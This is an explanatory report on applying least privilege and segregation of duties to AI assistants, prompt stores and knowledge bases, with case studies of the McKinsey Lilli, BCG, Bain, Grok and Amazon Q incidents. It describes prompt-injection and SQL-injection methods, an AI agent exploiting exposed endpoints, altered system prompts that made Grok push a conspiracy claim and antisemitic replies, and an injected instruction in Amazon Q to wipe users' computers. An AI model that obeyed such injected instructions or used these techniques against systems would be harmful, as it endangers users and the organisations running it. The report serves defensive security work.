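# Least privilege and segregation of duties for AI agents, prompt stores and knowledge bases

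## The parts of an AI platform and the rules for dividing access

Many organisations now run their own AI assistant. An employee or customer types a question, an application passes it to a large language model together with some of the organisation's documents, and the model writes an answer. The platform behind the assistant also includes several stores of text and a handful of passwords and keys, which other software in the organisation can often access.

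Least privilege and segregation of duties are rules for deciding who and what should have that access. Least privilege means that a person or program gets only the access its job needs. Segregation of duties means that no single person or program can both make and approve a sensitive change. Both rules are decades older than AI assistants. They matter for assistants because an assistant takes much of its behaviour from text in ordinary storage, so permission to edit a database table can be enough to change what it tells thousands of people. In 2026, the security company CodeWall reported that a single database command could have rewritten the instructions of Lilli, an assistant that 43,000 consultants at the consultancy McKinsey rely on, without any change to its code.

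### One question, from login to saved conversation

Suppose an employee asks her company's staff assistant how many days of parental leave she can take. She first signs in with a password or the company's single sign-on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this step, authentication, which only establishes who she is, from authorisation, which decides whether she may do a particular thing. In many designs, the application uses her credential only to sign her in and uses its own credentials after that.

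The application next loads the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator (here, the company) gives a model before any user's message. The company might use it to make the model answer only from staff policies, name the document it relied on, and refuse questions about colleagues' pay. System prompts and related settings, such as which model to call, are kept in a prompt store. This is often a database table that the application reads with a database username and password.

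The application then searches the knowledge base, which holds the documents available to the assistant, usually in short passages called chunks. Another program added them earlier in a process called ingestion, which requires write permission, whereas the application only needs to read. It looks for chunks that resemble the question, finds perhaps four paragraphs of leave policy, and adds them to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

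The application now sends the system prompt, the chunks and the question to the model, using a key that identifies the company to the model's provider. If the assistant has tools, meaning functions in other software that the model can request, the model may reply with a request to look up the employee's remaining leave in the personnel system. As Surapani and colleagues describe the sequence, the model emits a structured call, the host software, not the model, executes it, and the result goes back into the model's input, where it may affect what comes next. The host's credential for the personnel system determines whether the call can open only the employee's own record or everyone's.

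Last, the application saves the question and the answer, which requires a credential that can write to the conversations table. This can be the same credential that the application used to read the system prompt.

| Store | Credential in use | What reading it gives | What writing to it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt store | The application's database login | The assistant's instructions, including what it should refuse | Control over behaviour in every conversation that loads the prompt |
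| Knowledge base | A search login to read, an ingestion login to write | The documents, whether or not the person asking should see them | Control over answers that draw on the altered chunk |
| Conversations | The application's database login | Whatever users typed or pasted in | False or missing records, and altered history in any conversation the model picks up again |
| Tool and model keys | The login to wherever the keys sit | The power to do whatever the keys allow | The power to swap in another account or service |

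Write access to prompts and write access to chunks differ mainly in how far an edit spreads. If someone changes the number of weeks in one paragraph of the leave policy, employees who ask about leave get a wrong figure, but those who ask about travel expenses are unaffected because their search retrieves other chunks. An edit to the system prompt affects everyone who uses the assistant. It could remove the rule about colleagues' pay or tell the model to stop naming the documents it used. The smaller edit is not necessarily safer for the company, since a wrong figure in one policy may go unnoticed for longer than a change in the assistant's whole manner. Neither edit alters the program's code, so a review process that covers only code will miss both.

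### Roles, row-level security and reach

What a program may do in a database depends on the role it connects under. A role is a named set of permissions used by people or programs. The *Database Roles* chapter of the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, explains that a role can represent one user or a group, own tables, and grant privileges on the tables it owns. A role can also be a member of another role and use its privileges, so a login can have privileges that don't appear in its own list of grants. A service account is an account used by a program rather than a person. The staff assistant would connect under one or more service accounts.

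It is useful to work out each credential's reach, which is everything its holder can read, change or delete with it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a similar idea, the domain, as the set of objects that a principal can directly access at a given moment. A principal is the entity that receives the authorisations. Reach depends on the credential and has little to do with the program's purpose. If the assistant's login has permission to delete the payroll table, that table is within reach even if the assistant's code never mentions it.

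Permissions on whole tables are too coarse for something like saved conversations, where each employee should see only her own. Row-level security is a database feature that controls which rows a role may read or change. The table's owner writes a policy, a condition that the database tests on each row, such as whether the name in the row matches the name of the current role. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* gives the example of a table of user accounts in which Alice may change her own real name. When she tries to change the administrator's, the policy excludes that row, so the database reports that it updated zero rows and gives no error. When she tries to delete from the table, the database refuses, because her role was never granted the privilege to delete. A well-protected table needs both row policies and ordinary table privileges.

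Row-level security has gaps that matter for an assistant. It is off by default, which leaves every row open to any role with access to the table. Even when it is on, the policies don't apply to superusers, roles with a special bypass attribute or, normally, the table's owner. They therefore don't restrict an assistant that connects under the login that created the tables, unless the owner explicitly opts in. They also don't cover commands that act on a whole table, such as the one that empties it. If the application connects under one service account for all employees, a policy that compares names with the current role cannot tell those employees apart, so the application has to pass each employee's identity another way. The manual also warns that when a policy looks up a reader's clearance in a second table, and an administrator lowers the clearance and edits the protected text at the same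 moment, the database can check the old clearance and show the new text.

### Least privilege and segregation of duties

The 1975 paper is also the usual source for least privilege. *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces the paper's principles to a list of five that Saltzer published in 1974, based on experience with Multics, an early multi-user system. The list had grown to eight by 1975, and *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes the eight as staples of security teaching and practice ever since. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error, since a program can harm only what its privileges cover.

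The US standards institute NIST makes least privilege a requirement in control AC-6 of its *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), commonly known as SP 800-53. The control covers users and also "processes acting on behalf of users", which fairly describes an AI assistant. NIST adds that organisations should consider creating extra processes, roles and accounts to achieve least privilege, so they may well need to replace one login that has too much access with several narrower ones. AC-6(8) deals with software that runs at a higher privilege level than the people who invoke it, since those people may indirectly gain privileges that nobody assigned to them. It applies, for example, to a staff assistant whose personnel credential opens everyone's record.

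Segregation of duties comes from bookkeeping. David Clark and David Wilson made it central to commercial computer security in a 1987 paper comparing military and commercial policy. They argued that military rules mostly guard against disclosure, while businesses worry more about fraud and error, and so about who can alter the records. In their example of a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises payment, so nobody can get a payment made for nonexistent goods without accomplices. They applied the idea to software with the rule that whoever creates or certifies a procedure for changing the data may not also run it. The paper prompted a three-day workshop that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

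The matching control, AC-5, is called "separation of duties". It requires an organisation to write down which duties need separating and to set up access accordingly. NIST says the purpose is to reduce the risk of malicious activity "without collusion", which concedes that two people who agree to cheat can still do so. One of its examples is that staff who administer access should not also administer the audit records. NIST's August 2025 update to the catalogue did not change the text of AC-5 or AC-6.

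A role can easily satisfy least privilege and still break segregation of duties. Suppose a prompt editor drafts, checks and publishes changes to the staff assistant's system prompt, and her role can only read and write the prompt store. She can change what the assistant tells the whole company on her own, and so can anyone who gets her password. She uses every permission she has, so removing some would not help, and the job itself has to change. She might draft changes, a colleague might approve them, and a publishing program with its own service account might copy approved versions into the prompt store. This still fails if the colleague also has the database administrator's password and can skip the approval step. NIST warns more generally that violations of segregation of duties can span systems and applications.

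### SQL injection, prompt injection and the confused deputy

An attacker who can steer a program that already holds a password does not need to steal one. One well-known method is SQL injection, named after the language applications use to send commands to most databases. Suppose the company's intranet has a box where staff type a name to find a phone number, and the application pastes the typed text straight into its database command. Someone types a name followed by a fragment of SQL. The database receives a single string and runs the fragment as part of the command, perhaps returning the salary table along with the phone number. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the typed value separately, so that the database engine never interprets the value as an instruction. When programmers forget to use them, the injected fragment runs under the application's role. If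 that role can read only the phone list, the attacker cannot get the salary table this way.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the likeness between the two attacks is misleading. In its example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score each CV against the job requirements, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the application. The model follows that line as an instruction, although it was supplied as data. Programmers can prevent this in a database because the engine handles commands and values differently. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, which includes both the system prompt and the CV. Marking untrusted text, training models to rank some instructions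 above others and scanning for attacks all lower the odds of success, but David C doubts that any of them will ever stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection. That is a judgement about how current models work, and many researchers are trying to overturn it, but anyone who builds an assistant today has to plan for some attacks succeeding.

David C prefers to classify the problem as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The compiler also wrote debugging output to any file a user named. The company's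 billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler's licence covered that file, and the billing records were lost.

Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user's and its own, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both name a file and carry the right to write to it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a token for the billing file, which the user could not have done.

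Least privilege would have partly helped here. The compiler needed to write only the statistics file but had a licence for the whole directory. A licence for that file alone would have saved the billing records, though a user could still have named the statistics file and had the compiler overwrite it. Narrowing a deputy's privileges limits the damage a trick can do but doesn't make the deputy harder to trick. David C regards a model as "inherently confusable", a deputy that no one can fully fix, so much of the case for narrow privileges around AI models is likewise about limiting damage.

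### Why agents strain these rules

The staff assistant described so far answers a question and stops. An agent is a model that calls tools in a loop, using each result to choose the next step.

Least privilege assumes that somebody can say in advance what access a job needs, which is realistic for ordinary software. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses the phone app as its standard of comparison. A developer builds the app for a fixed set of tasks and lists the permissions it wants, and a reviewer can read the code to see whether each one has a use. An agent gets a task in plain language and takes steps that nobody wrote beforehand, so the reviewer has no such code to read. In the paper's example, a user tells a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, saying that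 the job is done. Nobody could have listed the right permissions before the user gave this task. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and it should touch nothing else in the user's session.

Next the user asks the same agent for a summary of issue 745. The permissions should change again, but the agent's working text may now include whatever other people wrote on that page. The operator can wipe the working text, which is secure but loses the work so far, or keep it and try to derive new permissions with possibly hostile text present. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about fixed, manually written access policies, which quickly become outdated because an agent's plans change as new facts arrive. Both groups want to keep the old principles, but they object to the assumption that a fixed list can express them.

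Text that redirects an agent is hard to rule out because the redirection is often welcome. An agent summarising issue 745 may find that it depends on another issue, and a good summary would then cover both. A hostile comment on the same page can redirect the agent in the same way. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish the two by where the text came from and how far it moves the agent from its task, but the origin of an instruction is hard to establish in present systems. Surapani and colleagues add that the model that chose an action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate parties. A valid credential shows the service that the software may connect, but not whose words led to the request.

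The main argument for placing access limits outside the model is that they apply consistently. A database role refuses the same requests whatever text the model has read, while a model trained to refuse improper requests can make mistakes. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that an attacker can look for the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate guard gets wrong. David C concludes that designers should assume a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of every tool the model can call, and choose the model's tools on that basis.

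David C also passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent that reads email from strangers gets no privileged tools. The rule is harder to apply to a knowledge base. If several hundred employees can add documents, a strict reading would limit the assistant to the privileges of the least trusted of them whenever it retrieved a chunk, and most companies would probably find such an assistant too weak to be worth running. Any looser reading requires knowing who wrote each chunk and who could have altered it since, which depends on who has write access to the store.

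## McKinsey's Lilli: prompts, documents and messages behind one database connection

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* (2026) reports that in February 2026 anyone on the internet could have gained write access to the database that held the instructions for McKinsey's staff assistant. CodeWall sells automated security testing and ends the post by inviting customers, but nobody else has described the flaw in detail. McKinsey has confirmed that a vulnerability existed and that it fixed it, but has published little more. The outline of the case is therefore well supported, but most of the numbers come only from CodeWall.

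McKinsey launched the assistant, Lilli, in 2023. Jacky Wright, then the firm's chief technology and platform officer, explained how it works to the technology news site The Stack in early 2025. Lilli is a large RAG system that searches all the firm's knowledge by meaning and keyword, and its answers cite the source documents.

### From a search log to the production database

CodeWall gave the job to an AI agent that had no login and no inside knowledge. The agent found that McKinsey had left the documentation for Lilli's API open to the public. An API is the set of web addresses, or endpoints, through which other programs send requests to a platform. The documentation listed more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which accepted requests without a login. One of those 22 saved users' searches to the database.

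Requests to that endpoint arrived in JSON, a text format that gives every value a field name. A search might have a field named "query" with the value "parental leave". McKinsey's programmers had passed the values to the database as parameters, so malicious SQL typed as a search would not have run. But their code pasted the field names straight into the SQL command, and a caller can change a field name as easily as a value. Michael D'Angelo, a co-founder of the AI testing company Promptfoo, points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* (2026) that parameters cannot protect table and column names, because these are part of the command itself. The usual remedy is to accept only field names on a fixed list. D'Angelo finds the flaw plausible and cites a similar one recorded in 2026 in Payload CMS, a system for managing website content.

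The agent noticed that the database's error messages repeated field names word for word. It made fifteen more attempts, learning more about the command's structure from each error, until live data came back. CodeWall says the whole process took under two hours, and its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that it used $20 worth of model tokens. Price also said that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. ZAP, a widely used free scanner, also missed it when CodeWall tried it. Edward Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), says this is probably because most testing tools vary the values they send but not the field names.

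CodeWall then lists what the agent could reach:

| Material | Claimed amount |
|---|---|
| Chat messages, in plain text | 46.5 million |
| Files | 728,000 |
| User accounts | 57,000 |
| Chunks in the knowledge base | 3.68 million |
| Prompt and model configurations | 95, across 12 types of model |

The application also returned a record to anyone who supplied its identifier, without checking whether the caller was allowed to see it. The agent combined this flaw with the injection, which let it read individual employees' search histories. The list covers the prompts, the knowledge base and the conversations. CodeWall does not report finding the keys that Lilli uses to call outside models, though it describes more than a million files and 217,000 agent messages passing through such services.

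The agent found the flaw on 28 February, and CodeWall emailed McKinsey's security team on 1 March. On 2 March McKinsey's head of information security asked for the evidence, and by the end of the day the firm had closed all the unauthenticated endpoints, taken the development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. CodeWall published on 9 March.

### Why one role for everything is dangerous

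Read access alone would have made this a large data exposure, but CodeWall says that the injection also allowed writing. It says that Lilli's system prompts were in the same database and that an attacker could have rewritten them with one UPDATE command in a single web request. CodeWall does not say that its agent changed any prompt, and it describes its testing as limited to verifying the flaws.

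Later writers state the claim more firmly than CodeWall did. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), by Jon Iwry, and a security director quoted by The Stack both refer to 95 fully writable system prompts. CodeWall counts 95 *configurations* and lists them under "Beyond the Database", among things the agent found across the wider platform. It states only afterwards that the prompts shared the database. It is therefore unclear whether the agent read the configurations through the search log or by some other route, and whether it tested its permission to change them.

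Nobody has published the permissions in Lilli's database either, so the claim that one role served several features is an inference from the reported access. An injected command runs under the role of the feature that received it. If a command sent through the search log could read conversations and update prompts, the role behind the search log must have had both privileges. That role certainly had some write access, because the endpoint added rows to a log. Updating the prompts requires a further privilege, as well as database software that lets an injected fragment start a second command, which some connectors do not allow.

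A company could end up with such a role without anyone choosing it. Suppose the developers of a staff assistant start with one database login, which they allow to load prompts and save conversations for the chat feature. Then they build a page where administrators edit the prompts, so they let the login update them. The ingestion program needs to add chunks, so they give the login that permission too. A year later, a developer adds a search log. This feature only needs to insert rows into one new table, but the developer reuses the existing login because it already works.

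The database role used to write the search log can also change the assistant's instructions, although no one decided that it should. An attacker who gets a command into the log can therefore update the prompts table. The next time an employee opens a conversation, the application loads the altered text and passes it to the model as the operator's instructions, so the attacker doesn't need prompt injection, which may fail.

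CodeWall says such an edit could, for example, skew the financial advice that consultants receive, remove the rules that stop Lilli disclosing internal data, or make Lilli include confidential details in answers that a consultant then pastes into a client's document. In the last case the attacker would need no further access to the database, since McKinsey's own staff would send the data outside the firm.

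Sharing a role also means that the prompts are only as safe as the least careful feature in the application. Developers probably review a prompt editor with some care. They are less likely to worry about a search log, which seems to hold nothing of value. And there are many such features. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of 200 endpoints has a 1% chance of containing an exploitable injection flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them has such a flaw is

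1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If all 200 endpoints connect under a role that can update the prompts, the chance that an attacker could use a flaw to rewrite them is also 87%. If only five connect under such a role, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. Real flaws are not independent, because programmers copy one another's code. The more the flaws cluster, the smaller the difference between the two chances becomes, though it would disappear only if every endpoint had the same flaw.

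The alternative is to give the search log a database role that can only insert rows into its own table. McKinsey would still have had to fix the injection flaw, and an attacker could still fill the log with junk or misleading entries. But any injected update to the prompts table would fail because the role would lack the privilege to make it.

Each separate role adds a password to store and replace, and each new feature may break if it is granted too little access, which is presumably why developers reuse the login that works. Separate roles confine an attacker who uses injection to the connection that the flawed feature uses. But an attacker who takes over the server can read every password the application holds, and can therefore use all of those roles. For this reason, the password that can change prompts is best kept out of the chat application. The application reads prompts thousands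 of times a day but doesn't need to write them, so this restriction should add very little work.

Mandatory peer review of prompt changes was the control that mattered for xAI's chatbot Grok and Amazon's coding assistant Q. It would not have closed this route by itself, because an attacker who writes directly to the table can change prompts without submitting them for review.

### What McKinsey disputes

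McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (11 March 2026) and said it had fixed the flaw within hours. Its investigation, for which it hired an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

This seems to contradict a report of 46.5 million readable messages, many of which CodeWall says concern client work. Kiledjian distinguishes between what an attacker could have reached, what the agent opened and what it copied out, which the post does not separate. CodeWall mostly describes what could have been reached, while McKinsey's finding concerns what was opened, so both may be right. A query can count the rows in a table without returning any of them. CodeWall published no commands, screenshots or evidence of the limits of the role's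 privileges, and Kiledjian says it is unclear whether CodeWall's figures describe records that the agent retrieved or only row counts.

The figures are roughly plausible, though the message count is higher than expected. McKinsey's own case studies, as D'Angelo reports them, mention more than 200,000 documents and more than 500,000 prompts a month. Dividing 3.68 million chunks among 200,000 documents gives a believable 18 or so chunks per document. But even three years at 500,000 prompts a month would produce only 18 million prompts, or 36 million messages if each prompt received one answer. The table could reach 46.5 million messages only if usage outgrew the published rate or the table also holds something besides questions and final answers, and the row count alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

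McKinsey's finding is also limited to client data, whereas CodeWall reports seeing at least one real employee identifier. McKinsey did not mention prompts. Iwry recommends that after such an incident a company ask whether anyone altered the model's behaviour and whether the assistant's earlier answers need rechecking. An investigation of who read the data would not answer either question. There is no sign that anyone tampered with Lilli, but McKinsey has not said publicly that it checked.

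According to the Financial Times, McKinsey said that it kept the underlying files separately. FStech's *McKinsey working to fix flaws in AI system after hack* (2026), which relays that newspaper's coverage, reports that the intruders gained access to the *names* of hundreds of thousands of documents. This fits CodeWall's own description of the 728,000 files, which lists file names, download addresses and paths in Amazon's S3 storage service but does not mention the agent opening any file. In a RAG system, however, keeping the files elsewhere gives limited protection, because ingestion copies a document's text into chunks, and a person who can read the chunks can read much of the document without opening the file. The separation would therefore have protected mainly the files that had not been ingested.

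Kiledjian also thinks the post contains too little detail to establish full read and write access in two hours and fifteen attempts, since blind SQL injection, in which the attacker infers data piece by piece from indirect signs, is usually slow. Detailed error messages may explain the speed. He also questions whether McKinsey's public policy for reporting vulnerabilities permitted anyone to explore a live database. Price told The Stack that in CodeWall's view it did, and that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before agreeing on a publication date. If so, McKinsey could have objected to the claim about rewritable prompts, which stayed in the post. This gives the claim some support, but only Price has described the review, and McKinsey may have corrected some errors without endorsing the rest of the post.

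Kiledjian is clearly right to dispute CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian replies that this depends on whether the company logs changes to its database, keeps earlier versions of its configurations and watches for unusual activity. An administrator can have a database record every change to a prompts table, with the time and the role responsible. CodeWall's warning applies to companies that monitor only their code and servers, and there may be many of those. A shared role also makes this problem worse. If the audit record is another table that the same role can edit, the attacker can change the prompt and then delete the entry about it. NIST's advice to keep audit records away from the staff who administer access applies to service accounts as well.

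### An ordinary flaw with a larger effect

Several security specialists object to calling this an AI hack. Nobody tricked Lilli's model, and its training did not affect the outcome. D'Angelo describes exposed documentation, missing logins and unsafe SQL as a familiar chain of application failures. Rajat Rai, the security director quoted by The Stack, lists the same failures and calls them classic ones "that just happened to reach an AI system". Kiledjian regards the AI label as effective marketing for a textbook web flaw.

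That description of how the agent got in is fair, and hardly anyone disputes it. The same writers add that the AI system changed the consequences, which D'Angelo attributes to the backend that Lilli's prompts reportedly shared with its other data. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* (2026) also concludes that an old bug had new effects, but notes CodeWall's commercial interest in the story.

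Write access to a production database has always been dangerous, since an attacker could alter prices, salaries or bank details, but a company can catch those changes more easily than changes to prompts. Accountants check a ledger against bank statements and invoices, and a false payment eventually fails to match. If an attacker adds a paragraph telling a model to favour one kind of recommendation, the company has no comparable records to check it against. The ordinary remedies for injection would have prevented the entry at McKinsey. Separating the prompts matters when those remedies fail somewhere, as they probably will across more than 200 endpoints.

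The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and failures involving AI, classifies the Lilli case (entry 1412) as an incident rather than a theoretical weakness because CodeWall alleges real access to a live system. The entry's only report is CodeWall's own post.

### BCG and Bain

After Lilli, CodeWall ran its agent against BCG and Bain, McKinsey's two main rivals. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* and *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* (both 2026) report serious flaws at the two firms. CodeWall picked them because it expected them to have the same kind of problem, so three successes out of three are weak evidence about companies in general. Across the three firms, quite different entry points led to similar access.

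| | McKinsey, Lilli | BCG, data warehouse | Bain, Pyxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Search log with an injection flaw, no login needed | Endpoint that ran any SQL it received, no login needed | Password in public web code, then an endpoint that accepted raw SQL |
| Reported database access | Read and write | Read and full write | Read and write across 11 databases |
| Assistant's instructions | Readable and, CodeWall says, open to rewriting | None reported | Readable by any logged-in user |
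| Reported to the firm | 1 March | 12 March | 17 March |
| Fixed | 2 March | 14 March | 19 March |

BCG's endpoint was an internal tool that ran database queries for analysts. Parameterised queries can't protect such a tool, because the user is supposed to supply the command. Its safety depends on who can log in and what its database role is allowed to do. According to CodeWall, the endpoint required no login, and its service account had full write privileges over a warehouse of pay records, job histories and data for assessing company takeovers. Analysts mostly need to read data. With a read-only role, anyone could still have read the warehouse without logging in, but an outsider could not have altered the figures that BCG's consultants use to advise clients. Altered figures are dangerous in the same way as a rewritten prompt, because both mislead consultants through a source the firm trusts.

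BCG gave feedback on drafts of the post but declined to comment for it. Rankiteo's *Bain & Company and Boston Consulting Group* (2026) reports BCG's position second-hand, by summarising a Financial Times report. The summary gets the year of the disclosure wrong, so it should be read with some caution. BCG reportedly said that it had fixed the problem within hours and that the flaw affected only an isolated warehouse of anonymised, public data. That description of the data is hard to reconcile with CodeWall's, which includes commercially licensed data about individuals, the real names of BCG employees and the client cases that 399 of them were working on. The claim about timing is easier to reconcile, since BCG received the full evidence on 14 March and fixed the flaw that day, two days after CodeWall's first notice.

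OODA Loop's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey* (2026) describes Pyxis, a Bain system that helps part of the firm's private equity practice assess companies and includes a chatbot for questions about consumer spending. CodeWall's agent found a working username and password in a JavaScript file that the Pyxis website sent to every visitor's browser. That login opened only a dashboard, some reports and the chatbot, none of which looked very sensitive. From there the agent found an endpoint that accepted raw SQL and returned the results inside error messages. The database account behind this endpoint had hundreds of permissions and roles. A user with modest access could therefore use an account with far more access, the situation that NIST's control AC-6(8) addresses.

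The data this account could read included 9,989 conversations with the chatbot, some of them from clients' staff asking about competitors, and the platform's activity log. The log contained 36,869 complete login tokens, each valid for 365 days and stored beside the email address of the employee it belonged to. A login token is signed text that a browser sends to show that its user has already logged in. The server accepts it from anyone who holds it, so a person who copies one needs neither the employee's password nor a code from their phone.

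An attacker who could read this log could act as any employee whose token had not expired, with all of that employee's permissions on the platform, even though an account that can only read a log seems fairly harmless from its grants. An inventory of what a role can reach therefore has to include any credentials in the tables it can read, and everything those credentials give access to. A read-only role would have protected Bain's data from direct changes, but an attacker could still have used the tokens. The simplest defence is to keep tokens out of logs, where an email address and a time are normally enough.

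AI Directory's *Hacker says it accessed Bain Pyxis AI tool using public code* (2026), which draws partly on the Financial Times, reports that Bain brought in outside specialists, added further protections, and disagreed with CodeWall about the nature of the platform and the scale of the problem. Rankiteo adds Bain's statement that Pyxis runs independently of its core client systems and holds no proprietary data. If so, that separation would have contained much of the damage. CodeWall describes one possible gap in it, an endpoint that let any logged-in user create accounts and change entries in Bain's directory at Okta, a service that manages staff logins. Neither side has said whether that directory covered only Pyxis or other Bain systems as well.

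The answer would also affect how much the first repair achieved. Bain replaced the exposed password on 18 March, the day after CodeWall's email. Changing a password stops the old one from working, but it does not cancel tokens already copied or remove accounts already created. CodeWall says Bain had fixed all the flaws by 19 March.

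## Grok and Amazon Q: who may change an assistant's instructions

In 2025, two widely used assistants reached the public with instructions their makers had not approved. One was Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to people on the social network X. The other was Amazon Q Developer, which helps programmers write code. An outsider planted the instructions in Amazon Q, while xAI's explanation suggests that one of its own staff changed Grok's. By contrast, there is no sign that anyone rewrote the prompts of McKinsey's Lilli.

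### Grok's prompt in February and May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok then began telling users about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that journalists, courts and human rights groups widely dispute. It often did this in reply to unrelated questions. The examples in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* include questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and how many times HBO has renamed its streaming service.

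Within two days xAI published a statement, which VentureBeat reprinted in full. In it, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said the change had circumvented its code review process for prompts. xAI did not name the person, show the added text or explain how the change bypassed review. Grok's replies attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but Grok has no information about who edited its prompt.

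xAI had given a similar explanation in February. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that users found a line in Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. xAI left its prompts open for users to read, and it removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. Babuschkin concluded that the system was working as it should.

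In February, one employee wrote an instruction and put it live for everyone, which segregation of duties is supposed to prevent. Users caught the change quickly. In May, someone bypassed the review process, which suggests that at least one person's account could change the live prompt directly.

### Whether xAI's remedies held

xAI promised three things in May. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. It would add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review. And a team would watch for bad answers around the clock.

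Less than eight weeks later, on 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI traced this to a code update at about 11 p.m. the night before, which had unexpectedly restored a set of deprecated instructions. One was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another was to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, which led it to echo extremist posts.

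The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. xAI says it noticed the replies that morning, so its monitoring apparently worked, but the bot must have kept running for some three hours or more before anyone switched it off.

The extra checks on employees may also have worked but not applied to the July update, which xAI did not describe as unauthorised. A change to the surrounding program brought old text back, apparently without anyone editing the prompt itself. A review of prompt files alone will miss this kind of change.

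xAI published Grok's prompts on GitHub, but readers could not have seen there the instruction that the company later blamed. The software developer Simon Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness does not appear in the history of the published prompts. He thought xAI's manual process was inadequate and suggested that the public copy should update automatically whenever the company deploys a new prompt.

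There is little later evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine AI companies, found that only xAI and Anthropic publish the system prompts of deployed models. It covers evidence collected until 3 June 2026 and gives December 2025 as the last update to xAI's prompts. Outsiders cannot tell whether the prompts went unchanged for at least five months or the public copies fell behind again. Hall (2026) reports for the technology site 9to5Mac that xAI has since released newer models, including Grok 4.6 in August.

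xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) counts system prompts among the company's safeguards and describes real-time monitoring, but it doesn't specify who reviews changes to prompts. Prompts are also not on its list of information that xAI may publish. The security measures it describes, such as encryption and role-based access, are meant to stop people stealing xAI's models. Clark and Wilson criticised military computing for the same emphasis on preventing disclosure. xAI may well have controls on prompts that it doesn't describe, but outsiders still have to take its promise of mandatory review on trust.

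### An outsider's instruction in Amazon Q

Amazon Q has an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, keeps the extension's code in a public GitHub repository, where anyone may propose a change by opening a pull request. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported that an intruder had added text to the extension telling the assistant to wipe users' computers. The intruder claimed to be exposing Amazon's "security theater".

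According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build system held an "inappropriately scoped" GitHub token, a credential that lets a program act on a repository. The intruder used the token to add malicious code to the repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

A second bulletin, AWS (2025), explains how an outsider could get the token. CodeBuild, the AWS service that compiles and tests code, could be set to build every pull request automatically, including those from strangers. Building a pull request runs its code, which could search the build machine's memory for the token. The token gave write access to the repository; read-only access would have been almost no use to a thief, since the repository was public. AWS now recommends that customers review such write permissions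 and revoke them "unless absolutely necessary".

The intruder made the change on 13 July, and Amazon released it in version 1.84.0 on 17 July. That version stayed available until 19 July, according to TechTarget's *What Amazon Q prompt injection reveals about AI security*. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 installs of the extension, but that figure counts every install since launch, not the number of people who received the bad version.

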